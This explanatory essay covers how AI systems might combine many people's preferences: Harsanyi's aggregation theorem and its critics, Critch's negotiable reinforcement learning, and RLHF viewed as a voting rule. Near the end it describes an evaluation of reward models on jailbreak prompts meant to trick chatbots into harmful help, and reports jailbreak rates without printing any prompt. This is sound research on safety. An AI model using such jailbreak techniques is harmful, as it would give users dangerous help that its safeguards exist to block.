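Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it justified utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The utilities in Harsanyi's sum come from people's attitudes to gambles. They put outcomes in the same order as well-being does, but the theorem does not guarantee that differences in utility match differences in well-being.

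Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, as it might be if people are cautious about gambling with it. If Ann's well-being is 100 and Ben's is 0, their total well-being is 100 and their total utility is 10. If both are at 49, their total well-being is 98 and their total utility is 14. A utilitarian prefers the first outcome, but a robot that maximises the sum of utilities prefers the second. The robot gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

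Harsanyi thought Sen wanted to add up utilities while refusing to call them welfare, and described this as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen's logic, because reaching utilitarianism requires the extra premise that utility increases linearly with well-being. They think the theorem matters even without this premise, because it links caution about one's own well-being to concern for equality between people. If everyone is cautious about gambles with their own well-being, a planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions must favour the worse-off.

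Other defenders of Harsanyi have tried to close the gap:

- Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that "well-being" never had an exact quantity attached to it before decision theory. Asking whether one life goes twice as well as another is like asking whether one box is twice as big as another without saying whether that refers to side length or volume. Harsanyi was then free to choose a measure, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word. She concedes, however, that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because nothing in his theorem makes the weights equal.
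- Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of utility functions at once, and claimed that it answers at least one of Sen's main objections.
- Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, begin with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. They prove that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then evaluate outcomes by a weighted variant of the same utilitarian sum.

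Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepted that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out. He did not think this feature settled the normative question.

For a robot's designer, much of this is a question of what to call the objective, but it has one practical consequence. If a robot estimates utilities from the risks people take, its estimates will reflect their attitudes to risk as well as the strength of their preferences. On a scale from 0 to 1, it will assign middling outcomes a higher utility for a cautious person than for a bold person who benefits just as much from them, so it will tend to steer the cautious person towards compromises.

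### Diamond's coin

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) objects to one of the theorem's assumptions. The economist Uzi Segal explains the objection with two patients who need the same kidney. Each has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving it to either patient produces a sum of 1. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of one half, so the sum is again 1. A robot that maximises the sum is therefore indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the kidney to the first patient, but most people think the toss is fairer.

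No weights make the toss better than both alternatives, and with unequal weights the robot strictly prefers one patient. The difficulty comes from the independence axiom, which requires a robot that finds two outcomes equally good to find any gamble between them equally good too. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* proves that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances are inconsistent with this axiom.

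Harsanyi answered in 1975 that a society should be at least as rational as its members, so if individuals should satisfy independence, society should too. Critics reply that rules for individual choice have no special authority over how goods are divided between people. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, keeps Harsanyi's framework but redescribes the outcomes, so that losing the kidney on a coin toss counts as a different outcome from losing it by decree. If people care about the procedure, their utilities reflect this, and the weighted sum can favour the toss. A robot that takes this approach has to learn what people think of procedures as well as results.

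### Russell's treatment of many humans

Russell's first principle for beneficial machines is that a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. This does not specify how to combine the preferences of different people. In his slides, Russell first presents Harsanyi's result, including the condition that people agree on probabilities, and then lists cases that pose problems for it.

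The first is the utility monster, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that maximising the sum means giving it everything. In the office-supplies example, Ben becomes a small utility monster when his utilities are multiplied by anything above 10.25. The robot then makes 90 staples, which leaves Ann with 9. Putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 limits how much any one person can count, but it also ignores real differences in need.

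A sum also counts people's wishes for others to suffer. Suppose that Ben resents Ann so much that he subtracts her whole utility from his own. His utilities for 90 paperclips, 50 of each and 90 staples become −45, 0 and 45. Adding Ann's 81, 50 and 9 gives 36, 50 and 54, which are Ben's original numbers. Ann's preferences no longer affect the result, and the robot makes 90 staples as if it served only Ben.

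Russell proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. For Ben, this means adding his original utilities to Ann's, so the robot returns to 90 paperclips. The proposal is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem in this case, because it is equivalent to giving Ben's spiteful utility a weight of one and Ann's utility a weight of two. But the robot would have to separate spite from everything else that shapes Ben's choices. Envy is especially hard, since someone who minds having less than a neighbour may be envious or may have a fair complaint.

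The last difficulty is deciding whose utility to include in the sum. In his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), Rohin Shah describes what Russell calls the "Somalia problem". Even if there were an acceptable way to compare people's utilities, household robots that maximised everyone's total utility would leave for Somalia, where people need help more, so nobody would buy one.

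The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so a manufacturer could keep the robot at home by giving its owner more weight. If an hour of the robot's work does 20 times as much good for a stranger abroad as for the owner, the owner's weight must be more than 20 times the stranger's, and the robot then comes close to serving only its owner. A designer can also decide in advance who counts, as the MPAG definition does with its fixed list of N humans, but everyone not on the list then gets a weight of zero.

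## The view that people should agree a policy in advance, even when their beliefs differ

A fixed weighted sum is a sound rule for a shared robot only if its principals agree on the probabilities. People who share a robot may disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. Andrew Critch, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that the principals should bargain over a complete policy before the robot starts work. Under the policy he derived, the robot gives more weight over time to whoever predicts events better.

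Critch set out the idea in January 2017 in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. Critch and Russell restated the theorem later that year and discussed its implications for contracts and shared products. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) added an experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. The theorem is the same in all three papers, and the framework is called negotiable reinforcement learning (NRL).

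Critch worried that people might not share powerful AI systems at all. If a couple cannot agree on how a household robot should behave, each of them may buy a robot, and the two machines may get in each other's way. If two countries cannot agree, each may rush to build its own system and spend less time making it safe. Critch therefore looked for policies that each party would find as attractive as possible in its own judgment, and he wanted to simplify the bargaining.

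MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Critch's result, gives a reason why developers should want to share. If alignment is very difficult, whether a superintelligent system is aligned with anyone matters far more than which group's values it is aligned with. But MIRI also observed that developers disagree widely about how difficult alignment is, so this argument will not persuade all of them, though a policy that each party prefers to racing might.

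### A bet on the colour of a cake

In the example that runs through the three papers, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. The robot can split the cake or give all of it to one person, and it will see the colour of the cake before it decides. Neither person cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes, and neither thinks this is a reason to change their mind.

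Splitting the cake gives each person 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to splitting. Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer matters to whoever is holding the money, even though it wouldn't otherwise affect what either person does.

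A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. The colour does not change what the cake is worth to anyone, so such a robot does the same thing whichever colour it sees.

| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

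When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could use the colour to break the tie. Critch and Russell find that Alice still cannot expect more than 20 in this case, and the same is true of Bob when Alice's weight is exactly 2/3. With any fixed weights, at least one of them expects less than the 27 that each would expect from the bet.

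### Deriving the changing weights

The theorem gives the form of every Pareto-optimal policy for principals with different beliefs. The proof has four steps.

1. Describe the robot's task twice, once as Alice sees it and once as Bob sees it. Each description is a POMDP that contains one person's utility function and that person's probabilities for how the world will change and what the robot will observe. The two POMDPs must have the same actions, the same possible observations and the same number of time steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other.
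2. Plot every policy as a point. Its horizontal position is the utility Alice expects, according to her beliefs, and its vertical position is the utility Bob expects, according to his. The robot may also pick between policies at random before it starts, so the points fill a convex shape, which has no dents. Every point on the upper-right edge of such a shape maximises w_A x + w_B y for some weights. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B] for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
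3. Imagine a single POMDP that begins with the toss of a biased coin. With probability w_A the robot finds itself in Alice's POMDP and receives her utility, and with probability w_B it finds itself in Bob's and receives his. The robot does not see how the coin lands. Its expected utility in this imaginary problem is exactly the weighted sum from step 2, so the Pareto-optimal policies are the ones that solve a single POMDP.
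4. A robot that solves this POMDP keeps a belief about the coin and updates it by Bayes' rule. After a series of observations, the probability that the coin chose Alice's world is proportional to w_A multiplied by the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to those observations.

Write hᵢ for everything the robot has seen and done by step i. The robot's next action a must then maximise

w_A · P_A(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) · E_A[U_A | hᵢ, a] + w_B · P_B(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) · E_B[U_B | hᵢ, a].

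Here P_A(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) is the probability, under Alice's beliefs, of the robot's observations so far, given its actions. The expected utilities depend on what the robot will do later, so the calculation starts from the final step and works backwards.

This rule differs from a fixed weighted sum in two ways. The robot uses Alice's beliefs to estimate how well an action serves Alice, and Bob's beliefs to estimate how well it serves Bob. The robot also multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has observed, so the better forecaster gains influence. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, these probabilities are always equal, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights. The result extends to any number of principals.

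The coin is only a device for the proof, and Critch remarks on how odd it is. It links a fact to a value, because either the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is correct, or the world works as Bob believes and his is. Critch speculates that someone whose mind worked this way might experience the change in weights as finding the answer to a moral question. More simply, the robot can be seen as settling bets. If the principals could still make a bet that both would like and the robot could settle, its policy is not yet Pareto-optimal.

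In the cake example, let Alice's current weight be a and Bob's be b. Giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30a and splitting it is worth 20a + 20b, so the robot gives it all to her when a is more than twice b. If the two start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of a to b becomes 0.9 to 0.1 and Alice gets the whole cake, while Bob gets it if the cake is green.

Alice and Bob do not gain from a bet if they disagree less. If Alice is 60% sure of red and Bob is 60% sure of green, a red cake moves the ratio of their weights only to 0.6 to 0.4, and the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. A bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them, less than the 20 they get from splitting. Half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, so with equal starting weights each person must be more than two thirds sure for a bet to be worthwhile.

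Strong disagreement can also make the starting weights less contentious. With the original 90% beliefs, the robot follows the same betting policy for any starting weights between 4.5 to 1 in Alice's favour and 4.5 to 1 in Bob's. If Alice and Bob agreed about the colour, the robot would split the cake only when neither person's weight was more than twice the other's.

### Choosing the starting weights

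Critch's theorem, like Harsanyi's, does not specify how to choose the weights. Even a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would never agree to it. Critch points out that the theorem also doesn't account for each party's fallback if they don't reach an agreement, which negotiators call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

Critch's example of two countries shows why fallbacks matter. Suppose that the cake stands for control of the future, and each country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race for the whole of it. Each then expects 0.8 × 30 = 24 from racing. Neither country would stop racing in return for splitting the cake, which is worth 20, but both would stop for a bet on its colour, which is worth 27 to each. In this case the bet would replace a dangerous contest with a harmless one, as Critch hoped.

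To find a bet like this, the two countries need to disagree confidently about another question that the robot can settle by observation. They also have to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, an assumption Critch calls critical. If Bob has already seen the cake and Alice has not, she should treat his confidence as information and change her own estimate. She might accept a lower weight in return for hearing what he knows. Critch left the design of such trades as an open problem.

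### How quickly the weights move

Small differences between forecasts can compound into large changes in weight. Suppose the robot observes ten events before it reaches the cake, and Alice gave each a probability of 0.6 while Bob gave each 0.5. If all ten events happen, Alice's weight grows by a factor of (0.6/0.5)¹⁰, or about 6.2, relative to Bob's. Even if Bob had bargained for three times her weight at the start, she would now have slightly more than twice his, and she would get the whole cake.

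Ten out of ten is a lucky run for Alice. If such events really happen 60% of the time, the ratio moves against her whenever one fails to happen, and a shift of this size takes about 90 observations. But a robot that records what it sees all day could make thousands. After 1,000 observations of this kind, the ratio would usually be more than a million to one, so the robot would in effect be working for Alice alone and the outcome of the original bargaining would hardly matter. Neither person has any reason to object in advance, because each is confident in their own forecasts.

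### The grid experiment

Desai and colleagues tested the scheme in a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves around a grid of squares. Some squares are marked as goal 1 and others as goal 2. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ground is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent always knows where it is. It plans in advance, using an approximate method that computes the best action for a sample of 331 possible beliefs, then acts according to its current belief about which principal's world it is in.

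The researchers first ran the agent in a world where every move succeeded. It set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner of the grid, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned round and headed for goal 1. Eight successes have a probability of 1 under Principal 1's beliefs and 0.8⁸, about 0.17, under Principal 2's, so the agent had multiplied Principal 1's relative weight by about six.

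In the second run, the ground was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Under this scheme, a principal who claims to be certain can permanently lose all influence over the robot after one event they had ruled out.

In the experiment, an agent built on the theorem behaved as the theorem predicts. This result was almost certain, because the researchers gave the agent both principals' beliefs and utilities and computed the policy from them. No people took part, so nobody had to negotiate or explain their beliefs.

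### The reviewers' doubts

In the published NIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the second reviewer calls the work "conceptually genius" in some sense, but questions whether real principals would insist on Pareto optimality. The reviewer thinks that people often choose a fairer arrangement over a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. The cake bet might put them off, for example, because one person always ends up with nothing.

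The second reviewer also considered it impractical to assume that the robot knows its principals' beliefs, since they may not want to reveal them or may be unable to state them precisely enough. The third reviewer agreed that this was a problem and added that people often cannot give exact probabilities. The authors responded with references on how to elicit beliefs, and neither reviewer changed their assessment.

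The first and third reviewers found the experiment thin. The theory concerns an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world, but in the experiment the agent could see all of it.

The third reviewer also objected to the name. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by acting and observing the rewards it receives. The agent in the paper receives complete models of the world in advance and uses them to calculate what to do, which is planning under uncertainty. The objection is fair, and it also matters for comparing NRL with assistance games, because an NRL robot knows from the start what people want and the robot in an assistance game does not. Critch listed learning both utilities and beliefs among the remaining problems, and suggested CIRL as a model for learning utilities.

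### Whether the scheme rewards honest forecasts

The third reviewer liked that each principal has an interest in providing a model that predicts the robot's observations well, and thought that this "eliminates the problem of cheating". The theorem assumes that everyone already knows everyone else's beliefs, so cheating isn't possible there, but the remark matters when the robot has to ask the principals what they believe.

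This is partly true. If Alice wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of her weight relative to Bob's, reporting her true probabilities would be optimal. But she wants cake, and neither the paper nor the reviews work out what she would report to get it, although the example is simple enough to check.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and Bob reports his beliefs honestly. Alice still thinks a red cake is 90% likely, but she tells the robot 50%.

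- If the cake is red, the robot multiplies her weight by 0.5 and Bob's by 0.1. The ratio is five to one, and she gets the whole cake, just as she would have done by being honest.
- If the cake is green, the robot multiplies her weight by 0.5 and Bob's by 0.9. Bob's weight is less than twice hers, so the robot splits the cake. An honest report would have left her with nothing.

Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 by her true beliefs, compared with 27 if she reports honestly. Any report between 20% and 55% for red would have the same effect. She wins the whole cake on red as long as she gives red more than twice Bob's 10%, so she can move some of her honest 90% to green as insurance.

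As a result, Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 by his own beliefs, which is less than he would get if the two of them split the cake. He can protect himself by reporting 50% as well. The table shows what each person expects, by their true beliefs, for each pair of reports.

| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| **Alice reports 50%** | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

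Whatever Bob does, Alice does better by reporting 50%, and the same is true of Bob. If these are the only two reports they can make, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both lie, the robot splits the cake, and neither gains anything from the scheme.

One example is enough to show that rewarding good predictions does not by itself make people honest. It does not show how often lying would help, and Alice has to know roughly what Bob will say to choose her lie. Critch had already warned in 2017 that principals might misstate their beliefs and their fallbacks, and that a satisfactory method would have to prevent this or cope with it. People can also misreport what they want, which is a separate problem.

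### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Even if the principals are honest, many economists would not accept that the bet on the cake is a good policy just because Alice and Bob both want it. This objection is older than NRL. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997, Mongin (2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what to do for incompatible reasons.

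In Mongin's example, everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away the country's old way of life, which they would welcome. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. An international organisation is willing to build the bridge if the people agree. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

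Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that the mere fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason. The observer therefore has to look at people's reasons for their preferences. When those reasons contradict each other, the observer needs some further principle to choose between them. Mongin claims only that the agreement leaves open whether the organisation should build the bridge, not that it should refuse to.

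Mongin also shows that such cases arise easily. Under the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank two outcomes in opposite ways, someone can always construct a bet that both want. Alice and Bob meet these conditions, as will almost any two principals who have something to negotiate about.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which means death. With these utilities, a man prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each believes his chance is at least 85%, so both prefer the duel, although their chances cannot both be that high. For any odds they agreed on, at least one of them would prefer not to fight.

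The bet on the cake has the same structure. Once the robot has settled the bet, one person has a utility of 30 and the other has 0, whereas a split gives each of them 20. If their utilities are comparable, the bet reduces the total from 40 to 30 whatever the colour is. Alice and Bob expect to gain from the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong.

Gilboa and colleagues propose that society should respect unanimous preferences only for choices in which everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that a group's ranking meets this condition exactly when the group's probabilities and utility function are each a weighted combination of its members'. A robot built on this principle would average beliefs and utilities separately. With equal weights, it would consider red and green equally likely and split the cake.

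A decade later, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) proposed a different test in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*. They require that everyone prefers the exchange, and that there is a single set of probabilities under which it would be attractive to all of them. They reason that tastes cannot be wrong, so trade based on different tastes is welcome, but trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. The bet on the cake fails this test because Alice would need the chance of red to be above two thirds, while Bob would need it to be below one third.

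### How strong the objection is

Critch's papers do not discuss spurious unanimity, but they suggest a reply. The economists ask what an impartial observer should approve on society's behalf, while Critch asks what two parties will accept when either can walk away. Gilboa and colleagues limit their own claim in the same way. They argue only that society cannot justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel should not take place. If two countries will race unless someone offers them a bet, a split is not available, so it is not much of an objection that the bet is no better than a split from an impartial point of view.

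This reply works best when the principals bet only what is theirs, such as their own cake. It is weaker for governments, because their citizens would bear the loss. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial note on the economist, illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. A robot that settled such bets peacefully would be better than war, but citizens on the losing side could still complain that their leaders had gambled away their interests because of a forecast.

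The objection applies to agreements on procedures as well as on outcomes, and a policy for a shared robot is a kind of procedure. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a group that must choose a voting rule for an amendment. Some members support the amendment and believe that more than two thirds of the others do too. The rest oppose it and believe that more than two thirds are on their side. Everyone is happy to adopt a two-thirds rule because they all expect to win.

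The alternatives have weaknesses too, especially when people disagree because they know different things. Mongin gives an example with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They are asked whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. A person who knows how the game works will answer "odd" only after drawing a white ball, so if both answer "odd", both must have drawn one, and the total is two, which is even. An average of their probabilities would still favour odd.

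Economists call this problem complementary ignorance. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) notes that it affects even Gilboa and colleagues' restricted condition, which can force society to endorse an agreement that exists only because people hold different private information. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) suggests multiplying people's probabilities instead of adding them as a possible remedy. In its example of a horse race, two people's private information together leaves only one possible winner, and the geometric mean of their probabilities correctly identifies that horse.

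A person who has to act on other people's judgements may also doubt their consensus because of how they reached it. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers a decision-maker whose experts all put the same value on an option but hold different beliefs. She may take the disagreement as a sign that they know little, and choose a safe option instead. The paper finds the Pareto condition more plausible when she trusts the experts.

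Other recent work drops the assumption that each person has one exact probability for every event, which the third NIPS reviewer had also questioned. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who do not reason with exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that spurious agreement can still arise when people have ranges of probabilities. Two politicians may share the same range and still agree spuriously, because each can rely on a different probability within it. This kind of spurious agreement requires uncertainty about beliefs. When people share exact probabilities and are unsure only about their own tastes, as in Kurata and Nakamura (2026), *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, weighted sums of utilities work again.

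None of this work gives a robot's designer a way to tell which of the principals' disagreements are honest differences of opinion and which come from private information. An NRL robot rewards whoever predicts better in both cases. If Bob predicts better because he has seen the cake, the robot rewards him for information he could have shared with Alice. Sharing it would have ended the bet but done him no other harm.

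### After one side has lost

When the robot sees a red cake, Bob is about to receive nothing, though he had expected 27. He would now much prefer a split, so he has a reason to stop the robot, tamper with it or withdraw from the agreement. Alice can foresee this. If either of them can always force a split after losing, the bet is worth no more than a split from the start. Critch and Russell acknowledge this problem when they discuss contracts, and expect such bets to help only if the parties remain willing to uphold the contract afterwards. A court may be able to hold two companies to a contract, but two rival countries have no comparable authority above them.

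Desai and colleagues tried to measure this temptation. At each step of their two runs on the grid, they simulated 100 possible futures from the point of view of the principal who was going to lose, and recorded that principal's expected reward. In the world where every move succeeded, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned towards goal 1, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, Principal 1 stopped expecting a good outcome after the first slip. The measurements show when a principal would want to leave, but the simulated principals could not leave, so the experiment does not show whether cooperation would survive if they could.

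The results also suggest that losers may not accept that they lost fairly. After eight successful moves, Principal 2 still believes that the ground is slippery and sees the moves as a run of luck that had about a 17% chance of happening. In Principal 2's view, the robot has abandoned a principal who was right all along. A real person might have changed their mind about the ground by then, but would still want the robot to go to goal 2.

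In all three papers, the principals choose a policy and then do nothing more. Critch and Russell say that real principals usually continue to exist in the robot's environment, and that modelling the control they keep after the robot is created is a separate technical challenge. Two owners of a household robot, for example, will keep instructing and correcting it, and either can switch it off. Their later behaviour would also be evidence of what they want, but NRL cannot use it, because the robot's observations change only the weights, not the utility functions the principals supplied at the start.

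## The view that a voting rule should combine human feedback

Bargaining over a complete policy requires people who can state their utilities and probabilities. To train their chatbots, companies ask annotators only which of two answers is better. Some researchers argue that these judgements amount to votes, and that developers should choose deliberately how to count them.

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

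1. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, and annotators choose the better response in each pair they see.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y), to those choices. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.
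3. Developers train the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The reward model is fitted as if one noisy person with a single reward function made every choice, as in the one-human problem. In practice many people make the choices, and the model does not distinguish between them. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer y, the data look the same as if one person preferred y 60% of the time. This does no harm when annotators agree about what makes a good answer and sometimes make mistakes. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators' values differ, fitting one score to everybody is a way of combining their preferences, whether or not the developers think of it that way.

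The third step can magnify the result. With ideal training, the final probability of a response y is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is its score and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. If two responses differ in score by only 0.1 and β is 50, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e⁵, or about 148.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

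Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its most famous result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn everyone's rankings of the options into a group ranking, and he set four conditions for them.

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
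- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B. What they think of C makes no difference. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw the usual conclusion that we should give up the fourth condition and let opinions about C affect the ranking of A and B.

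Arrow's theorem applies to a reward model that learns only from rankings. The model's scores are numbers, so they always produce a consistent ranking, and the model must break one of the other conditions. But the theorem does not show that a fair reward model is impossible or that all rules are equally bad, and there are two ways around it.

One approach is to use cardinal information, meaning numbers for how much each person values each option. Adding up these numbers satisfies versions of all four conditions if the numbers are comparable between people.

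The other way is to find that some rankings never occur. In the office-supplies game, 50 of each is worth 50 to everybody, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ). The last two values cannot both exceed 50, so nobody ranks 50 of each last. When nobody ranks the middle option last, majority votes between pairs cannot form a cycle, and the majority's ranking is a reasonable answer. People's rankings of responses to an open-ended prompt seldom follow such a pattern.

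### Why standard training behaves like a Borda count

In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a standard reward model fitted to the preferences of people who disagree ranks responses by their Borda counts.

The proof uses a response's average win rate, which is how often annotators prefer it to another response drawn at random. This rate is the response's Borda count divided by a constant. When the fit is as good as possible, no small change to r(y) improves it, so the average win rate that the model predicts for y must match the one in the data. The predicted rate is the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the other responses z, which rises with r(y). A response with a higher win rate must therefore have a higher score.

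Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to differences between annotators. They treat these differences as one kind of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the feedback but is not given to the reward model. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen score for each response.

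A Borda count can differ from a sum. Suppose ten people share the office-supplies robot, four with Ann's preferences (θ = 0.9) and six with Ben's (θ = 0.4).

| The robot makes | Worth to each of the 4 like Ann | Worth to each of the 6 like Ben | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 81 | 36 | 540 | 8 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| 90 staples | 9 | 54 | 360 | 12 |

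The Borda winner, 90 staples, has the lowest total utility. Each person like Ben gains only 4 when the robot makes 90 staples instead of 50 of each, and each person like Ann loses 41, but a ranking records both differences as one place. The Borda count avoids the problem of units, however, because it uses only rankings.

In this example the Borda count favours staples, which most people prefer, but it does not always follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case with three responses. Response A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom value A at 0. Response C has a value of 2 for everyone. The average values are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a 60% majority prefers A to each of the others. But B beats C with 90% of the vote, which raises B's Borda score to 0.60, compared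 with 0.57 for A and 0.33 for C. A reward model fitted to these people's preferences would score B highest.

Developers can reverse that result without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues report that when annotators disagree about a pair, developers of many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice and discard the other votes as noise. A 60–40 preference then enters the data as if everyone agreed. Fitting the reward model to such data produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise majority votes they win. In the example, A wins two such votes, B one and C none, so A now comes first.

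No method of fitting a score to people's comparisons recovers total utility in every case, because the comparisons may not contain enough information to determine it. Suppose everyone values response A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse. Annotators split evenly between A and B in both populations, so any method that uses only their choices must give the same answer for both. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if people's differences from the average have the same probability distribution for every option.

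The two orders are most likely to differ when a few people have a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for students from low-income families, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer students may not learn how to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that a rule that gives intense preferences full weight could also be dangerous, because it would cater to the most extreme users.

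### An early experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, annotators had picked the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The two halves used different kinds of prompt, so a reward model could predict from the prompt which standard applied. To prevent this, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time.

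The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, as a reward model. They tested it on 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with human annotators about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

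They also tried their method, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that annotators disagree. The "cautious" rows in the table use a score near the bottom of the range (the 1st percentile) instead of the average.

| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
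| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution (mean and variance) | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
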